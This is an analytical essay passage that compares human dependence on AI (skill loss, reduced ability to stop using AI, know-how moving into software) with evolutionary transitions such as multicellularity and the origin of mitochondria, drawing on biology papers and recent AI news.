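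These results are reasonably consistent. People tend to keep or gain skill when they still do the task themselves and use AI for examples or feedback, and to lose it when AI does the part they would have practised. Most jobs don't test unaided skill the way a tournament does, and an employer that pays for finished work usually has little reason to check what the employee could do alone.

### How well skill loss matches the loss of parts

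By McShea's account, a cell loses a part because other cells do the part's job and maintaining it takes resources. People can lose skills for a similar reason, since skills take practice to maintain and people practise less when a machine does the job. Firms can also spend less on training when a machine does the job.

A lineage of cells loses parts over many generations, as mutants without them leave more descendants, whereas a doctor can lose skill within one career, without any selection. Because the human process is much faster, the slow pace of the biological one is no reason for comfort.

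The loss of skill that comes from relying on AI is also easier to reverse than a cell's loss of its parts. A red blood cell loses its nucleus within its own lifetime, but it follows an inherited programme, and the next one will do the same. A doctor who has come to rely on AI for colonoscopy could probably recover her skill by practising without it for a while, and her children are born as able to learn colonoscopy as their grandparents were.

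Recovery requires someone to learn from and a job in which to learn. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that firms are eroding both. AI produces work that looks finished, so managers conclude that they need fewer people and stop hiring juniors. Output holds up for a while because senior staff still understand the systems and can correct mistakes. When they leave, nobody has been trained to replace them. No one has to intend this, because each decision saves money in the year it is made.

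Suppose it takes ten years to become an expert in some trade, and experts then work for another thirty. If all firms stopped hiring juniors today, the number of experts would hold steady for ten years as the last trainees qualified, so counting experts during that decade would not reveal the coming decline. The number would then fall to half by year 25 and to zero by year 40. Firms could resume training at any point before then, but the longer they waited, the fewer teachers they would have.

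Rohde's paper is a conceptual argument and has no new data on how much firms have cut training. Its best evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. This supports Rohde's point that managers can misjudge what AI contributes. However, the trial did not measure skill, and coding tools have improved so much since that the slowdown is a poor guide to current ones. Rohde also assumes that firms will go on needing experts to check the AI's work. If AI becomes reliable enough to check itself, the firms may do fine, and the loss of skill would mainly affect people's bargaining power and their ability to do without the AI if they ever wanted to.

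Skill loss under AI assistance therefore partly resembles the simplification of cells. In both cases, an ability is no longer worth keeping once something else supplies it. Unlike cells, people can relearn the ability as long as teachers and junior posts survive.

The comparison also fails on whether the whole still needs its components. Specialisation makes cells complementary. In Michod's model, removing either specialist from a pair reduces the group's fitness from 1 to 0. Dividing human work into more and more occupations has had a similar effect. In Adam Smith's pin factory, which Doulcier and colleagues use to introduce the subject, ten men made about 48,000 pins a day, although none could have made 20 alone. A man who only sharpened points had a narrow skill, but the factory could not run without someone doing that job.

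Cells need each other in this way because the trade-off stops any one cell from being excellent at everything. The trade-off constrains an AI system much less if the system can do most tasks well and its owner can copy it. If a component that contributes 1 to both survival and reproduction replaces the survival specialist in Michod's pair, the group's fitness rises from 1 to 2. If a second such component replaces the other specialist, fitness rises to 4. Adding a survival specialist back would raise it to 6, but the group could now survive and reproduce without one.

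## How components lose the ability to reproduce and live alone

Components that depend on each other can still separate if each can survive and reproduce alone. Many biologists therefore treat the loss of that ability as the decisive step in an evolutionary transition. Jacobus Boomsma argues that this step turns a group into an organism, and that later evolution only elaborates the organism.

People gave up living alone thousands of years before AI, but they can still have children of their own. AI does not threaten that ability, but it could make people less able to go back to managing without AI.

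### Commitment to a helping role

Boomsma calls the decisive step somatization, after *soma*, the parts of a body other than its eggs and sperm. As Bourke summarises the idea, this step takes a different form in each transition. The ancestor of the mitochondrion came to live entirely inside a host cell and reproduce only along with it. A cell in a body permanently takes on a form that serves the body. An insect grows up as a worker physically unable to mate, although she may still lay unfertilised eggs.

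An insect can become permanently committed to helping or breeding only before she becomes an adult. In many paper wasps, helpers and breeders have much the same body, and a female who helps at one nest may later take it over or start her own. By contrast, an ant worker never grows wings, and in most species she cannot mate. Her diet and surroundings as a larva determine her role, which she cannot change as an adult.

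Such a commitment is advantageous only if helping stays better than breeding for a very long time. Suppose an insect can raise 10 offspring alone. If she helps her mother instead, the colony gains 12 siblings in nine generations out of ten, but only 5 in the tenth, when food is short. Siblings and offspring are equally related to her, so we can compare the numbers directly. A lineage that always helps averages 11.3 per generation, while one that helps in good generations and breeds in the bad one averages 11.8. Commitment is therefore better only if keeping the ability to breed lowers the second lineage's average by more than 0.5.

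Bourke doubts that outside conditions would favour helping for so long and suggests that colonies could create the advantage themselves. A colony with less conflict is more productive and grows larger. In a larger colony, each worker is less likely to replace the queen and so has less reason to compete. Division of labour also increases with size. Each change makes helping more productive, which makes the next change more likely.

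Bourke also questions Boomsma's assumption that the ancestral groups were closed to outside genes before somatization began. Workers that can no longer mate cannot bring in genes from outside, so somatization itself may have closed the groups.

### The separate germ line

A body cell gives up less than a worker does by committing permanently to a non-reproductive role. A worker that can still mate might inherit the nest if its queen dies. A body cell is less likely to get such a chance, because the germ line consists of many cells and doesn't depend on the survival of any single one.

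Very early in development, the embryos of humans and many other animals set aside the cells that will produce eggs or sperm. One unconfirmed explanation, which Bourke takes from Kern Reeve and Robert Jeanne, is based on the mutations that cells gather as they divide. Suppose that most cell lines in a body gather 10 mutations each, while one line gathers only 2. Two ordinary lines then differ by 20 mutations, but each differs from the cleaner line by only 12. If an ordinary line is not going to reproduce, its genes do better when the cleaner line reproduces than when another ordinary line does. This holds for every ordinary line, so the cleaner line could take over reproduction without suppressing the others by force.

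Not all multicellular organisms separate the germ line so strictly. *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* points out that exceptions are widespread in plants and also occur in some cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and corals. For example, a twig cut from a willow can grow into a tree that flowers. Cells that have irreversibly become body cells can often still divide, as liver cells do, but some, such as red blood cells, have lost that ability too.

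Among free-living single cells, mutants that don't produce helpers would probably take over, because they could use what other cells' helpers provide without spending resources on making their own. *Multicellularity makes somatic differentiation evolutionarily stable* argues that living in clonal groups prevents this, because the helpers' work then benefits mainly the reproductive cells that produced them. The researchers tested this argument by engineering yeast strains that differed only in whether they formed groups and whether some of their cells turned irreversibly into helpers.

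Insect workers have sometimes regained the ability to reproduce. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, a study of ants, found that worker sterility evolved 17 times and was lost 20 times. Losses can outnumber gains because several species descended from one ancestor with sterile workers may each regain worker fertility. Some termites, aphids and thrips have similarly lost a soldier caste.

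Regaining fertility may be relatively easy for worker ants because they inherit the same ovary genes that queens still need. But fertile workers still live in a colony. No known ant species has gone back to a solitary life, and the species that have lost their workers live as parasites in the nests of other ants. An ant lineage can therefore regain some reproductive autonomy without regaining the ability to live alone.

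### Why going back gets harder

Returning to single-celled life should be easy at first, because the cells in early groups can still live alone and living in a group has disadvantages. Yeast that forms clusters is about 10 per cent less fit than single-celled yeast when nothing favours clusters. *Pseudomonas* bacteria that form mats are about 20 per cent less fit than those that do not when they have no need to reach the surface.

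Libby and Ratcliff, in *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity*, proposed that evolution in groups can work like a ratchet, a mechanism that turns in only one direction. Cells in a group acquire traits that help them there but are harmful to a cell living alone. Each such trait makes a cell that leaves fare worse, so the group lasts longer and more of these traits can accumulate.

Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, turned the idea into a model. Cells live either in groups or alone, and the environment favours one or the other. At the start, the type that suits the environment has a fitness of 1 and the other a fitness of 0.9. While groups are at an advantage, grouped cells gain helpful mutations. A mutation that adds *s* to their fitness there also adds *s*/5 to their fitness in the environment that favours single cells. If it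 is a ratcheting mutation, it also takes *s* away from any descendant that goes back to living alone. After *k* ratcheting mutations of equal size, the advantage of living alone in an environment that favours it is

0.1 − 6*ks*/5

A typical mutation in the model has an *s* of about 0.03, which gives these values:

| Mutations gained in the group | Advantage of living alone, with ratcheting | Without ratcheting |
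|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| 3 | −0.008 | 0.082 |

After three ratcheting mutations, cells do better in the group even where conditions favour single cells. Without ratcheting, this would take 17 mutations. Ratcheting also takes time. When the researchers raised the initial advantage of single cells from 0.1 to 0.5, their simulations ended before ratcheting had any visible effect.

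Libby and colleagues also modelled a second kind of ratchet, which makes the return to single-celled life rarer. While groups are at an advantage, offspring that leave are largely wasted. If single cells leave no descendants at all, a lineage multiplies by 2 − *p* per generation, where *p* is the share of offspring that leave. A lineage that loses one offspring in ten multiplies by 1.9, and one that loses one in a thousand multiplies by 1.999. If both start at the same size, the second is about 66 per cent larger after ten generations. In the simulations, cells that started with a switching rate of 0.1 evolved a rate close to 0.001.

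Each ratchet strengthens the other. If the environment alternates every ten generations and both ways of life have equal advantages when conditions suit them, the best switching rate is high, about 0.2. But if ratcheting mutations reduce the single cells' advantage even slightly, from 0.1 to 0.07, the best rate falls below one in a million, and the ability to go back becomes almost worthless. Cells that switch less then spend more time in groups, where they can gain more mutations of the first kind.

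The model leaves out how groups are built, and biologists have tested few real traits for a ratcheting effect. One candidate is the higher rate of cell death that yeast clusters repeatedly evolve, possibly because dead cells let a large cluster break into smaller ones that grow faster. A yeast cell living alone would not get this benefit from dying. Ratchets would harm organisms such as slime molds, whose spores must become free-living cells again to feed on new food sources.

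Division of labour can also make a transition hard to reverse. In *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*, Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023) studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer. Productive work made copying less accurate, and groups often solved this by having some programs work while others reproduced. A program living alone has to do both jobs, so a group that has divided them has more to lose by breaking up.

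### Experiments in going back

Group living can start with a single mutation. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, single-celled yeast can evolve into snowflake-shaped clusters in as little as seven days. The mutation stops daughter cells from separating from their mothers.

Kuzdzal‐Fick, Chen and Balázsi (2019), in *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast*, tried to reverse such a change. They began with a yeast strain that naturally grows in clumps. Every day they let the liquid stand for 45 minutes so that large clumps sank, then started the next culture with a little liquid from the top. After 28 rounds, or roughly 190 generations, the average clump had shrunk from 9.47 cells to 3.33. In a second clumping strain, the average fell from 4.00 to 2.05. An ordinary laboratory strain that counts as single-celled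 averages about 2 by the same method, because many of its cells are dividing.

Selection for floating cells may not explain the whole decline. The researchers kept control cultures that they mixed thoroughly before each transfer, and clumps shrank there too, to 5.70 cells in the first strain and 2.54 in the second. The difference in diameter between these controls and their ancestors could be due to chance, but if it was real, ordinary laboratory conditions may also have favoured smaller clumps.

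All three evolved lines of the first strain had mutations in the same gene, *AMN1*, which affects whether daughter cells separate. These yeasts could return to single-celled life with modest drawbacks. The evolved cells grew faster than their clumping ancestors in favorable conditions but recovered less well from freezing and from exposure to hydrogen peroxide or alcohol.

Some algae return to living as single cells without any mutation. Libby and colleagues cite *Desmodesmus subspicatus*, a green alga that forms colonies when it detects chemicals from the water fleas that eat it. Without the water fleas, single cells displace the colonies. Because forming a colony is a temporary response in this alga, we can infer little from its return to single cells about lineages that have lived only in groups for a long time.

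*Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2025) found that the first adaptive changes in a yeast lineage still influenced its evolution hundreds of generations later. Animals have had much longer, more than half a billion years, to accumulate traits that are useless to a lone cell. None is known to have produced free-living single-celled descendants, and even the contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils needs an animal to live in.

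The successful reversals all come from groups near the beginning of the process. This is consistent with the ratchet, under which leaving should be easy early on. But nobody has followed a laboratory lineage long enough to see it reach the point where reversal becomes impossible.

### How far people had gone before AI

In *Human societal development* (2023), Yohay Carmel asked whether human society has changed over the past 12,000 years as groups of cells and insects did during their evolutionary transitions. He compared societies by size, specialisation and inseparability. He measured size by the largest political unit of each period, and defined inseparability as members' inability to leave and then survive and reproduce without any other society.

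| Period | Largest political unit | Population | Distinct occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15,000 years ago | A tribe made up of several bands | Hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| About 8,600 years ago | The town of Çatalhöyük, in modern Turkey | At least 3,500 | No sign of an increase |
| 5,800 to 5,100 years ago | The city-state of Uruk, in Mesopotamia | About 90,000, including the surrounding land | More than 10 |
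| From 5,100 years ago | Egypt | 0.9 million, later 1.6 million | More than 60 by 3,900 years ago |
| About 2,500 years ago | The Persian Empire | 17 to 35 million | No figure |
| About 2,000 years ago | The Roman Empire and China | Tens of millions | Several hundred in the Roman Empire |
| By 1982 | China | More than a billion | 5,412 on a later United States list |

The largest unit grew about ten-million-fold. Carmel deliberately recorded only new highs, so his series could not have fallen. World population rose only about 2,000-fold over the same period, so most of the increase needs another explanation. The count of occupations is rougher, because it compares trades named in Egyptian texts with a modern government's list.

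Carmel thinks inseparability has been nearly complete since the first Mesopotamian cities. In a band of hunter-gatherers, most adults had most of the skills needed to live, so a few could leave and start again. Early farmers could occasionally do this too, and his example is the Polynesian settlement of Easter Island. Greek colonies do not count as separation, because they kept relations with other Greek cities. After trades multiplied, no small group had all the necessary skills.

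A simple calculation shows how quickly specialisation raises the number of people who would have to leave together. Suppose everyone has one occupation, all occupations are equally common, and a group chosen at random needs at least one person from each. With *n* occupations, the group needs on average

*n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

people. That is about 8 for 4 occupations, 280 for 60, and nearly 50,000 for 5,412. A planned group could be much smaller, since it could choose its members and would have no use for tax lawyers. People can also learn new trades, which a muscle cell cannot. The calculation supports Carmel's view that individuals and small groups became inseparable, but a large and well-prepared group might still manage alone.

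He infers inseparability from the number of trades, because there is no record of how often groups left ancient societies and survived. This inference is reasonable for city dwellers but less so for farmers, who made up most of the population of early states and could produce much of what they needed.

Carmel hypothesizes from these trends that human society is undergoing a transition driven by culture and technology. He predicts that as societies become more complex, they should control their members more, meet more of their basic needs, and win a larger share of legal disputes against individuals. Their population size should also depend less on climate. None of these predictions would clearly distinguish his hypothesis from ordinary economic development, because a richer state can afford more officials and store more grain whether or not it is becoming an organism.

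### Is human society a higher-level individual?

Carmel notes an important difference between human societies and the biological transitions he studied. In those transitions, the first specialists were reproductive and appeared in groups of only hundreds. Other specialists came much later, in groups of millions. People began to specialise in non-reproductive work once societies reached a few thousand members, but they have never specialised in reproduction, even in societies of more than a billion.

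He explains this with the biologist Eva Jablonka's argument that genetic change requires some units to leave more descendants than others, whereas a society can reorganise itself when its members change their behaviour. That explains how a society could become complex without sterile workers, but such a society still differs from a beehive. A worker bee's genes reach the next generation almost entirely through the queen, so her interests lie with the hive, whereas people have their own children and can gain by favouring their family over the society.

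Sceptics have raised other objections, several of which Carmel reports. People learn far more and behave more flexibly than cells or worker insects, can change occupation several times in a life, and value their freedom. They also have divided loyalties, because one person may belong to a country, a church, a profession and an employer, each with different members, whereas a liver cell belongs to one body. Flexibility is the weakest objection, since a versatile person can still be unable to live alone. Divided loyalties are harder for Carmel to answer, because it is unclear which of the overlapping groups would be the new individual. He accepts that this makes human society unlike any organism.

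The economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall trace the change to farming. In *The Economic Origins of Ultrasociality* (2016), they compared people with the ants and termites that grow fungus for food. They argued that in both cases farming rewarded larger groups with a more complex division of labour, that such groups outcompeted others, and that individuals lost autonomy as a result. In a later article, which Carmel and colleagues summarise, Krall asked whether human culture is strong enough to control what she calls the "economic superorganism".

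The comparison with insects shows why a farming society could spread even if its members had less freedom. But a colony of fungus-growing ants is a family, while early states consisted largely of unrelated people, many of whom were forced to work. A peasant who surrendered grain to a tax collector lost autonomy to the other people who ate it, and we can explain that loss without treating the state as a superorganism.

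In *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) draw nearly the opposite conclusion about the same period. In their account, humans came closest to a transition as hunter-gatherers, whose egalitarian societies suppressed competition. Private property, population growth and inequality then revived competition and made a transition less likely. They also stress that hunter-gatherers moved freely between groups and cooperated with outsiders, which helped ideas to spread. By Boomsma's standard, such groups were too open to have led to a transition.

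Rainey considers what it would take for human groups to evolve as honeybee colonies did. A group would need a single reproductive line, like a queen's, with everyone else serving it. Members would then be close kin and daughter groups would resemble their parent group, so selection could act on whole groups and reduce people to parts of them. He calls the possibility "infinitely remote" and the prospect horrific.

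On balance, Carmel's evidence supports a long history of growing dependence but does not show that society has become an individual, because people lost functional autonomy while keeping reproductive autonomy. The loss was not always bad for them. Carmel notes that complex societies have protected their members better from hunger and violence while also controlling them more tightly.

### Leaving AI

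AI does not take away people's ability to reproduce, so somatization has no counterpart in human reliance on AI.

People could instead lose exit, the ability to stop using AI without losing more than they can bear. Switching AI suppliers is a weaker kind of exit than going without AI. A firm that can choose among five suppliers is well protected if one fails or raises its prices, but it may still be unable to operate without AI.

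One of the earliest tests of how people work after losing access to AI came in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. Their first analysis found that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. A later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. Some people probably got around the block. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so hardly anyone had had time to forget how to work without it.

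Losing a particular model can matter to people even when a newer one is available. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Many users objected, including some who had become attached to the older model's manner. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The protest worked because OpenAI still had the model and chose to offer it again.

Some employers have reversed automation. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people for the work again. The same year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls, then withdrew the cuts and admitted it had misjudged how much work remained. These are individual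 cases that became news, so we can't infer from them how often firms reverse automation or how many want to but can't.

Both companies changed course within about two years, when plenty of people still knew how to do the work, like the yeast that went back to single cells after 28 days. Their success is good evidence that exit is possible early, but we can infer little from it about how difficult exit will be after 20 years.

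The ratchet suggests why returning to work without AI might become harder. A hospital that relies on AI may reorganise its records so that software can search them quickly, even if doctors find them harder to read. Like the first kind of ratcheting mutation, this improves work with AI and worsens work without it. The hospital may later stop training people in the old procedures and sell the equipment those procedures require, which resembles the second kind because it makes a return less likely. Doctors' skills may also decline.

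Exit also depends on what others have done. Klarna could hire customer-service agents because other firms still employed and trained them. If a whole industry automates, each firm may believe it could go back by hiring, but there would be too few trained people for all of them to do so.

People can benefit from the ability to leave without ever using it. Suppose a city's payroll costs 100 a year with human staff and 80 with AI. If the city can easily go back to human staff, the supplier cannot raise its price by more than 20 without losing the contract. If going back would cost 130 a year, the supplier could raise its price by 50. Competing suppliers could keep the price down, but they would not restore the city's ability to do the payroll itself. A city that cannot easily go back is also in a weaker position to negotiate other terms, such as who sees the data or who can overrule a decision.

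This process partly resembles the biological ratchet. In both, a component or organisation changes in ways that benefit it while an arrangement lasts but leave it worse off if the arrangement ends. However, selection builds the biological ratchet over generations, and a cell cannot keep an ability in reserve for a future change. A hospital can pay for spare staff and practise working without AI if its managers think the protection is worth the money.

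Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people would be permanently disempowered only if they had lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI or temporarily handing decisions over to it would not be enough. For example, two cities might both have AI systems draft a budget that the council approves unchanged. One city has kept officials who could prepare a budget themselves, while in the other nobody understands how the figures fit together anymore. The councils have equally little influence this year, but only the first could easily regain it. The second still has the legal right to reject the budget, but that right would be of little use.

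Permanence is hard to prove because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failing to recover by a certain date does not show that recovery is impossible. Their framework also has no measured threshold. The second city could hire experts from the first, or train new ones over several years. Its loss would become permanent only if these options disappeared everywhere, or if whoever controlled the AI could stop people from using them.

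We can't tell whether yeast cells could live apart by looking at a healthy clump of them. Kuzdzal‐Fick and colleagues found out by selecting for single cells. Similarly, we can learn little about whether an organisation could stop using AI from watching it operate normally. A hospital could test this by running a ward without AI for a week and recording what went wrong. Even a successful week would show only that the current staff could cope, so the hospital would have to repeat the test as they retired.

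## How one partner in a merger takes control

Components that cannot leave a whole may still influence how it works. Honeybee workers can't found a colony by themselves, but they decide which larvae become queens and whose eggs survive. Mitochondria have no comparable influence over the cells they live in, and the host cell's nucleus now holds nearly all the genes they need.

People and AI systems are different kinds of partners, as were the host cell and the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. The origin of mitochondria is therefore a better guide than the beehive to how one partner in a merger could end up controlling both.

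### How genes moved to the nucleus

The ancestor of the mitochondrion had around 5,000 genes, according to *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content*. The DNA in a human mitochondrion now encodes 13 proteins. An inventory described in *Mitochondrial Proteomes in Neural Cells* lists 1,136 mitochondrial proteins across 14 human tissues, so genes in the nucleus encode about 99 per cent of them.

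Many of the ancestral genes disappeared because a bacterium living inside a cell no longer needed them, and others moved to the host's nucleus. Most of this happened early. In *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024) infer that the mitochondria of the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes, which lived about 1.8 billion years ago, encoded at least 69 proteins.

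A gene's move to the nucleus begins by accident, when a mitochondrion breaks up and pieces of its DNA drift in. If a chromosome has snapped, the cell sometimes seals these pieces into the gap as it repairs the break (Hazkani-Covo, Zeller and Martin, 2010, *Molecular Poltergeists*). This still happens in people. Wei, Schon and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear-embedded mitochondrial DNA sequences in 66,083 human genomes*, compared 8,201 children with both their parents. Two of the children had mitochondrial DNA in the nucleus that neither parent had there. That is about one birth in 4,000, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from one in 1,100 to one in 34,000.

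Nearly all of these pieces do nothing. Half of the distinct insertions that Wei and colleagues found were no longer than 156 letters, about a hundredth of the mitochondrial genome. According to *Continued Colonization of the Human Genome by Mitochondrial DNA*, whole genes seem to have stopped transferring in animals but still transfer in some plants.

A copied gene needs two additions before it can replace the original. One is a promoter, a stretch of DNA where the nucleus's machinery starts reading a gene. *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome*, a paper on the same process in chloroplasts, suggests that most copies acquire a promoter only when the DNA around them later rearranges. The other is the code for an address label, a short piece of protein that the mitochondrion's import machinery recognises. The gene needs this code because the cell now makes the protein outside the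 mitochondrion and has to import it. *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity* describes at least five import routes. Butenko and colleagues found that a few proteins still made inside mitochondria already contain something like an address label, so their genes would need fewer changes.

For a while, both copies may work. Plants of the genus *Dumasia*, in the bean family, read a gene called *cox2* from both the nuclear and mitochondrial genomes, according to *Evolutionarily recent, insertional fission of mitochondrial cox2 into complementary genes*. The cell needs only one copy, so it can lose either to a mutation. If it loses the nuclear copy, the transfer has failed and the mitochondrion is no worse off, but if it loses the mitochondrial copy, the nuclear one takes over and the mitochondrion can no longer make that protein itself. *A Census of Nuclear Cyanobacterial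 Recruits in the Plant Kingdom* treats this loss of the original as the last stage of the transfer.

### Why genes rarely move back

Butenko and colleagues describe working gene transfers from mitochondria to the nucleus as exceedingly rare, and transfers in the other direction as rarer still. A cell has many mitochondria and can survive when one breaks open, but it has a single nucleus and usually dies if that bursts, so mitochondrial DNA has far more chances to reach the nucleus than nuclear DNA has to reach a mitochondrion. A nuclear gene that did get into a mitochondrion would also have to spread through hundreds or thousands of copies of the mitochondrial genome.

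A difference in transfer rates is enough to move almost all of the mitochondrion's genes to the nucleus. Suppose a gene works equally well in either place, but its rate of transfer to the nucleus is 100 times its rate of transfer back. In the long run it will spend about 99 per cent of the time (100/101) in the nucleus, although the cell gains nothing from having it there.

Moving a gene to the nucleus may also save energy. *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer* (Kelly, 2021) points out that a human cell has about 5,000 copies of its mitochondrial DNA but only two of each chromosome. The cell therefore builds about 5,000 copies of a gene that stays in the mitochondria and two of a gene that moves. But it has to spend some energy importing the moved gene's protein into the mitochondria.

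In a simplified version of Kelly's calculation, let *N* be the number of copies of the mitochondrial genome and *d* the energy it takes to make one pair of DNA letters. Let *M* be the number of protein molecules the mitochondria need each time the cell divides, and *c* the energy it takes to import one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Three pairs of letters specify one amino acid, so moving the gene saves energy if

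3*d*(*N* − 2) > *cM*

The gene's length doesn't affect the comparison, because a longer gene increases the energy used on both sides in proportion. Suppose each pair of DNA letters takes 100 molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy, and importing each amino acid takes 2. A human cell then saves energy by moving a mitochondrial gene to the nucleus if it needs fewer than about 750,000 copies of the gene's protein. For a yeast cell, which has 200 copies of the mitochondrial genome, the threshold is about 30,000. Kelly's full calculation includes other uses of energy, such as building the import machinery. Kelly also finds that only genes for the most abundant proteins are worth keeping in the mitochondrion.

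Butenko and colleagues accept that moving a gene out of the mitochondrion saves energy, but doubt that this saving drives individual transfers. Most major lineages have kept much the same mitochondrial genes for a billion years or so, which would be odd if every transfer were beneficial. They argue that a newly transferred gene usually works slightly worse than the original. It would then replace the original mainly in small populations with high mitochondrial mutation rates, where chance can outweigh selection. The two accounts are compatible if a completed transfer saves energy but the steps leading to it are harmful.

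Neither account requires the host to gain anything from controlling the mitochondrion. Some biologists propose that genes moved because the host could regulate them better from the nucleus. Kelly replies that bacteria regulate their genes just as effectively, and Butenko and colleagues can't see how regulation from the nucleus would have helped immediately. So the host's control may be a by-product of accidental gene transfers, which mostly go from the mitochondrion to the nucleus, and of the resources needed to keep thousands of copies of mitochondrial genes. If so, people could also lose control to AI without anyone wanting them to.

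### Why a few genes stayed

One explanation for why some genes stayed in the mitochondrion is that their proteins are hard to import. Many of these proteins are hydrophobic (they repel water), so they tend to clump or end up in the wrong part of the cell.

The main alternative is that mitochondria need to keep these genes inside them. The proteins they encode form the core of the chain that passes electrons to release energy from food. If one mitochondrion runs short of one of these proteins, electrons back up and can damage the mitochondrion. Having its own copy of the gene lets that mitochondrion make more of the protein, whereas a gene in the nucleus would supply all the mitochondria, including those that already have enough. *Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane* supports this view by pointing out that chloroplasts, which evolved separately, also kept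 genes for their electron chains.

Butenko and colleagues conclude that each explanation accounts for some genes, but that even together they don't explain why lineages differ so much. The mitochondria of some single-celled organisms encode 67 proteins, while those of others encode only one or two.

A human cell that relies on its mitochondria for energy needs the 13 proteins encoded by mitochondrial DNA. But this gives the mitochondrion no control over the host, because it cannot make its output conditional on anything, whereas essential factory workers can strike until their demands are met.

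### Exploitation or a trap for both

The biologists Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued in 2017 that people too readily assume that an endosymbiont, an organism living inside another's cells, benefits from the arrangement. In their view, the host often simply exploits the endosymbiont.

*Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled organism that carries hundreds of green algae inside it, is a good test case because researchers can grow the two partners separately. Christopher Lowe, Michael Brockhurst and colleagues did so in 2016 at different light levels. In bright light, the hosts did better with algae than without, yet carried the fewest algae. In the dark, they did worse with algae. The algae photosynthesised less efficiently inside a host than on their own, and the researchers found no conditions in which both partners benefited.

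The host also eats its partners. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival* reports that *Paramecium* keeps digesting some of its algae even when it has other food and the algae have enough light to feed it, and digests more when it is starving or in the dark. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) reviewed this and similar work in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* and concluded that exploitation may often explain how such partnerships start. A partnership that benefits both sides from the outset needs safeguards against cheating, which take time to evolve, whereas a host that can digest its partner already has power over it.

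Gordon Bennett and Nancy Moran argued in 2015 that the host gets trapped too. Their main examples are sap-feeding insects, which rely on bacteria in their cells to make essential nutrients that sap lacks. Each mother passes only a small number of bacteria to her young, so chance strongly affects which ones survive, and harmful mutations build up. As the bacteria deteriorate, the insect has to evolve ways to keep them working, which makes it even more dependent on them. An insect whose bacteria cannot tolerate heat may be unable to live in hot places, even if the rest of its body could.

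A host can become dependent on a partner that began by harming it. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* mentions that researchers infected cells with parasitic bacteria and that, after several years, the cells could no longer live without them. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024) say in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* that newly acquired endosymbionts in insects and their relatives tend to be parasites. Transmission from parent to offspring then favours endosymbionts that help the host.

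Theory does not clearly predict that the host takes control either. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) models partners that cannot live apart and finds that conditions usually favour exploitation by the endosymbiont, especially when each host cell contains many endosymbionts. Endosymbionts in the same cell compete with each other, and those that exploit the host most leave the most descendants. The host evolves to exploit them in turn, and the result is often a stalemate.

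The *Paramecium* experiments are good evidence that hosts can exploit their partners, but they involve a partnership that both sides can still leave. They can't show how the much older partnership between hosts and mitochondria began. A host may also control its partner completely and still be unable to live without it, so the arguments about exploitation and entrapment can both be right.

The same could happen with AI. Today, people are more like the *Paramecium*, because companies decide how many copies of a model to run and when to withdraw it. A company could keep that power and still be unable to operate without the model.

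### Know-how that moves into AI systems

Rainey warns that the partner that starts a merger may not end up in control, and he compares the position people could end up in with that of the mitochondrion. He also considers what could happen if portable AI systems came to hold firms' routines and knowledge. He doesn't compare the individual steps of gene transfer with what happens to that knowledge, so the parallel in the table is an inference.

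| Step | A mitochondrial gene | A firm's know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | DNA escapes from a broken mitochondrion | Staff write down procedures, and software records their calls and decisions |
| Copy | The DNA joins a chromosome | An AI system learns from the records |
| Delivery | The protein gains an address label and enters the mitochondrion | The firm connects the system to daily work, and staff use its answers |
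| Decay | The mitochondrion's own copy mutates and disappears | Staff stop practising, and the firm stops training newcomers |

The customer-support software that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied had gone through the first three steps but not the fourth, because the human agents kept what they had learned from it when it broke down. The company had its know-how in both the software and the agents, like the bean plants with two working copies of *cox2*.

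Kelly's argument that central storage saves resources also applies to firms. Suppose an insurer with 2,000 claims handlers changes its rules. Training each handler for a day takes 2,000 working days. If updating an AI system takes 100, the insurer saves 1,900 days, minus the time spent running the system and getting its answers to the handlers. The more people hold the same knowledge, the more the firm saves by storing it centrally. Firms would do best to leave knowledge with staff where conditions change too fast to consult a central system. Similarly, a leading explanation for why mitochondria kept some genes is that conditions inside them change too fast for the nucleus to respond.

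Know-how that moves from people to software can return much more easily than genes that move from one organism to another. Professional Go players learned new moves from AI, and a company can have its software teach new employees. The transfer becomes one-way only if nobody pays for people to have the knowledge too, but a firm that already gets good answers from software has little immediate reason to pay for that.

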